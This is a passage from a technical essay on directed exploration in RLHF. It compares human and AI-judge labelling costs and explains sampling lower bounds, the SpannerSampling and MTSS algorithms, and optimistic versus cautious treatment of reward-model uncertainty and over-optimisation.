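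| Source of the label | Price | Labels that selection must save |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater, Banerjee and colleagues' estimate | $1.30 | 0.06% |
| Human rater, a much lower price | $0.10 | 0.8% |
| AI judge, majority of 32 votes | $0.0099 | 7.7% |
| AI judge, single vote | $0.0003 | 73% |

The lower price for human annotation comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The AI judge prices come from Banerjee and colleagues' bill of $1,053 for judging 105,882 pairs 32 times each.

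With human raters, selection covers the cost of its extra responses even if it saves only one label in a hundred. When each label is a single vote from an AI judge, selection must cut the number of labels almost fourfold to break even, and some published savings are smaller than that. With a language model whose tokens cost 100 times as much, selection would have to save 6 per cent of labels when each label costs $1.30.

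The calculation leaves out the cost of training. It also assumes that a developer can run a model whose weights change after every batch as cheaply as a company runs a fixed one for many customers.

Cheap AI labels also compete with directed exploration for budget. A tenfold saving from directed exploration reduces the effective price of a $1.30 human label to 13 cents, but a synthetic pair cost Banerjee and colleagues about one cent. On helpfulness, models trained on synthetic pairs made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars and then stopped improving. Human data became competitive only at about $13,000, and then did better on two of three models. On summarisation, it never caught up. These experiments used fixed datasets, so they did not test human labels selected by directed exploration. Still, directed exploration with people seems most valuable where AI judges are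 unreliable or their labels have stopped helping.

Generation becomes expensive when good responses are very rare. In Xie and colleagues' two-response example, finding the good response takes about 518 samples when β = 0.02, which cost 3 cents at the prices above. When β = 0.01, it takes 268,000 samples, which cost $16. Finding a response with a probability of one in a billion would cost about $59,000 per prompt.

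### A lower bound on sampling

Foster and colleagues prove that no clever choice of labels can remove this sampling cost in general. In their setting, every response y has d numerical features φ(y), and the candidate policies have the form

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β) / Z,

where ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ is the sum of the features weighted by the numbers in θ. The best policy is one of the candidates. A learner can request samples from any candidate policy, but sees the features of a response only after drawing it. Each label is a numerical score.

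Their Theorem 2.1 takes weights θ of length at most 1 and rewards that differ by at most 1. To guarantee a nearly optimal policy, an algorithm must in the worst case either label at least an eighth of all possible responses or make a number of sampling calls on the order of

min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C},

where C is the coverage coefficient. If d is at least 1/β³, the first term is never the smallest. The number of calls then has to grow with C until it reaches exp(1/(2β)), which is 7 × 10¹⁰ at β = 0.02 but only 148 at β = 0.1.

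The proof uses a problem in which the reference model almost never gives one valuable response. The learner could try to make that response common by guessing θ. For illustration, suppose the reference model gives it a probability of exp(−1/β) and gives nearly all the rest to a response whose features are zero. Let a measure how closely the guess matches the correct direction, from 0 for a right angle to 1 for an exact match. The odds of drawing the valuable response are then about exp(−(1 − a)/β). With β = 0.02, a guess with a = 0.98 produces it about one time in four, but a guess with a = 0.5 produces it about once in 70 billion samples. When there are many features, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the correct one, so a search over θ takes exponentially many guesses. The learner can instead draw about C samples from the reference model.

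XPO needs on the order of d²/ε² labels in this setting regardless of coverage, where ε is the acceptable shortfall. Good coverage is therefore needed to keep the number of samples low, but not to save labels.

The bound applies only to algorithms that access the model by sampling from these policies. A developer can add information from outside this framework, such as human-written answers or a stronger model's solutions. In a real model, labels on similar responses may also help an algorithm find the hidden response.

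Even with good coverage, some methods can be computationally inefficient. Foster and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 concerns algorithms that send raters only responses drawn from policies of the form above, which include online DPO and XPO. Under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems, no such algorithm can always keep both the number of labels it needs and its running time manageable, even if the running time may grow polynomially with exp(1/β). Xie and colleagues had left open whether XPO's training problem can always be solved efficiently. The theorem implies that, under the same conjecture, it cannot, even for these simple policies.

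### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues get around this second obstacle with SpannerSampling, which does more work when it generates responses.

The algorithm begins by drawing many pairs from the reference model and measuring each pair's uncertainty with Das and colleagues' formula. It collects a label for a pair only if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2, the constant λ is 1 and many pairs differ by one unit in the same feature. After n labels on such pairs, their uncertainty is 1/√(1 + n), so the algorithm stops collecting labels for them after 24, however many more pairs it draws. A pair that differs in a new feature has an uncertainty of 1, so it gets a label. The labelled pairs form the "spanner", a small set that covers the feature differences likely to matter to the best policy.

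In the second phase, the algorithm repeatedly fits the reward and collects more labels. It compares a response from the reference model with one from a policy based on the estimated reward. If the pair's uncertainty is still above the threshold, the algorithm treats the two responses as equally good, regardless of their estimated rewards.

To sample from this policy, the algorithm draws responses from the reference model and accepts each with a probability proportional to exp(estimated reward difference/β). This usually takes about C draws because the algorithm ignores uncertain estimates. Otherwise, a badly wrong estimate could favour responses that the reference model produces far less often than those the best policy gives.

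Leaving out constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs

labels: (R²/β) × d²/min{ε, β}, and samples: C × (R²/β²) × labels²,

where R is the range of the rewards. The number of labels does not depend on coverage. But with R = 1, d = 10 and β = ε = 0.1, the formulas give 10,000 labels and 10 billion × C samples, so the guarantee describes how the costs scale and is not a practical budget. The final policy is expensive to use as well, since each answer to a user also takes about C draws.

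Foster and colleagues tested nothing on a language model. RepExp is a simplified, practical version of the same idea.

### Exploring one step at a time

Searching step by step can take far fewer samples than generating whole responses. A response that depends on five choices, each with a one-in-ten chance of being right, appears about once in 100,000 samples. If the learner could recognise the right choice at each step and continue from there, it would need about ten samples per step, or 50 in total.

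Foster and colleagues' multi-turn algorithm, MTSS, can return to any partial response and sample the next token from there. It learns about the last position first and works backwards, collecting informative partial responses along the way. The number of sampling calls it needs depends on token-level coverage, the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any single next token. If that factor is 2 at each of 200 tokens, the coverage coefficient for whole responses can be as large as 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

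This requires that a weighted sum of features can describe the best policy at every token, which is not guaranteed even if one can describe it for whole responses. The number of samples also depends much more heavily on the other quantities than it does in SpannerSampling, and Foster and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. A step could be a lemma in a proof instead of a single token, which is closer to how a person would search.

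### Optimism while collecting labels, caution afterwards

Generating more responses, and more unusual ones, also makes it more likely that the highest-scoring response is one the reward model has overrated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that a reward model can be accurate on average and still mislead training, because the policy concentrates on responses whose scores are too high.

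Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the 990 responses that resemble the labelled data and 1 for the ten that are unfamiliar. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, an unfamiliar response gets the highest score about 99 per cent of the time, and that score is typically about 1.5 points above the response's true value.

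Even without an exploration bonus, ordinary training moves the policy toward responses unlike those from which the reward model learned. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation to this shift. Even unlimited labels on the starting model's responses may therefore not lead to the best policy. The paper proposes repeatedly correcting the reward model for the current policy's responses without collecting more labels. Directed exploration can instead collect new labels on those responses, but until the labels arrive, optimism makes over-optimisation worse.

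A single formula covers both attitudes to uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a range of plausible rewards r for each response and derive two values that can replace the reward in KL-penalised training:

optimistic: β log(average of exp(r/β)); cautious: −β log(average of exp(−r/β)).

If the plausible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the two values become μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β). Both approach μ as β grows, so the choice between them matters most when the penalty is weak (small β), which is also when exploration matters most.

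In the earlier example with four heads, every head gives response A a score of 3, while C gets 0, 0, 1 and 4. With β = 0.5, A's combined score is 3 under either rule. C's is 3.31 under the optimistic rule, above A's, and 0.31 under the cautious one. While raters are available, the optimistic ranking is useful because comparing A with C will help show whether the fourth head's score is accurate. Once labelling has ended, a policy that favours C relies on one head whose score differs sharply from the other three.

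The timing of the last label therefore matters. In the earlier three-response example, XPO raised the probability of an untested response from 1 per cent to 67 per cent. If that response is worth 0 and training stops before a rater judges it, the policy earns an average reward of 0.16, compared with 0.48 for the best policy. One unfavourable label could have corrected this. Xie and colleagues set their bonus to zero in the last iteration of their experiments, which reduces this risk. VPO reverses the sign of its bonus when no new labels will arrive.

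Selection makes it easier to keep optimism and caution separate, because the policy can learn from a point estimate that is neither optimistic nor cautious, as in Asghari and colleagues' system. A developer could go further and subtract a penalty for disagreement when training the policy for release. A loss bonus puts exploration into the policy that users will eventually receive, so someone has to remove its effect before release. SpannerSampling combines optimism and caution in one algorithm by requesting labels on uncertain pairs but ignoring reward estimates that remain uncertain.

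*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) argues that RLHF and DPO both treat the estimated reward as the true one, and adds a pessimistic correction to DPO. Unlike earlier corrections of this kind, it does not require the developer to know which policy produced the labelled responses.

Caution also depends on good uncertainty estimates. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five heads, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71 per cent. By the same formula, 100 heads would reduce this error to about 14 per cent. The normal approximation can also be far too severe. It gives −2.3 for C, although no head scores C below 0. If all the heads share a mistake, they will agree on a score that is too high, and neither rule will correct it.
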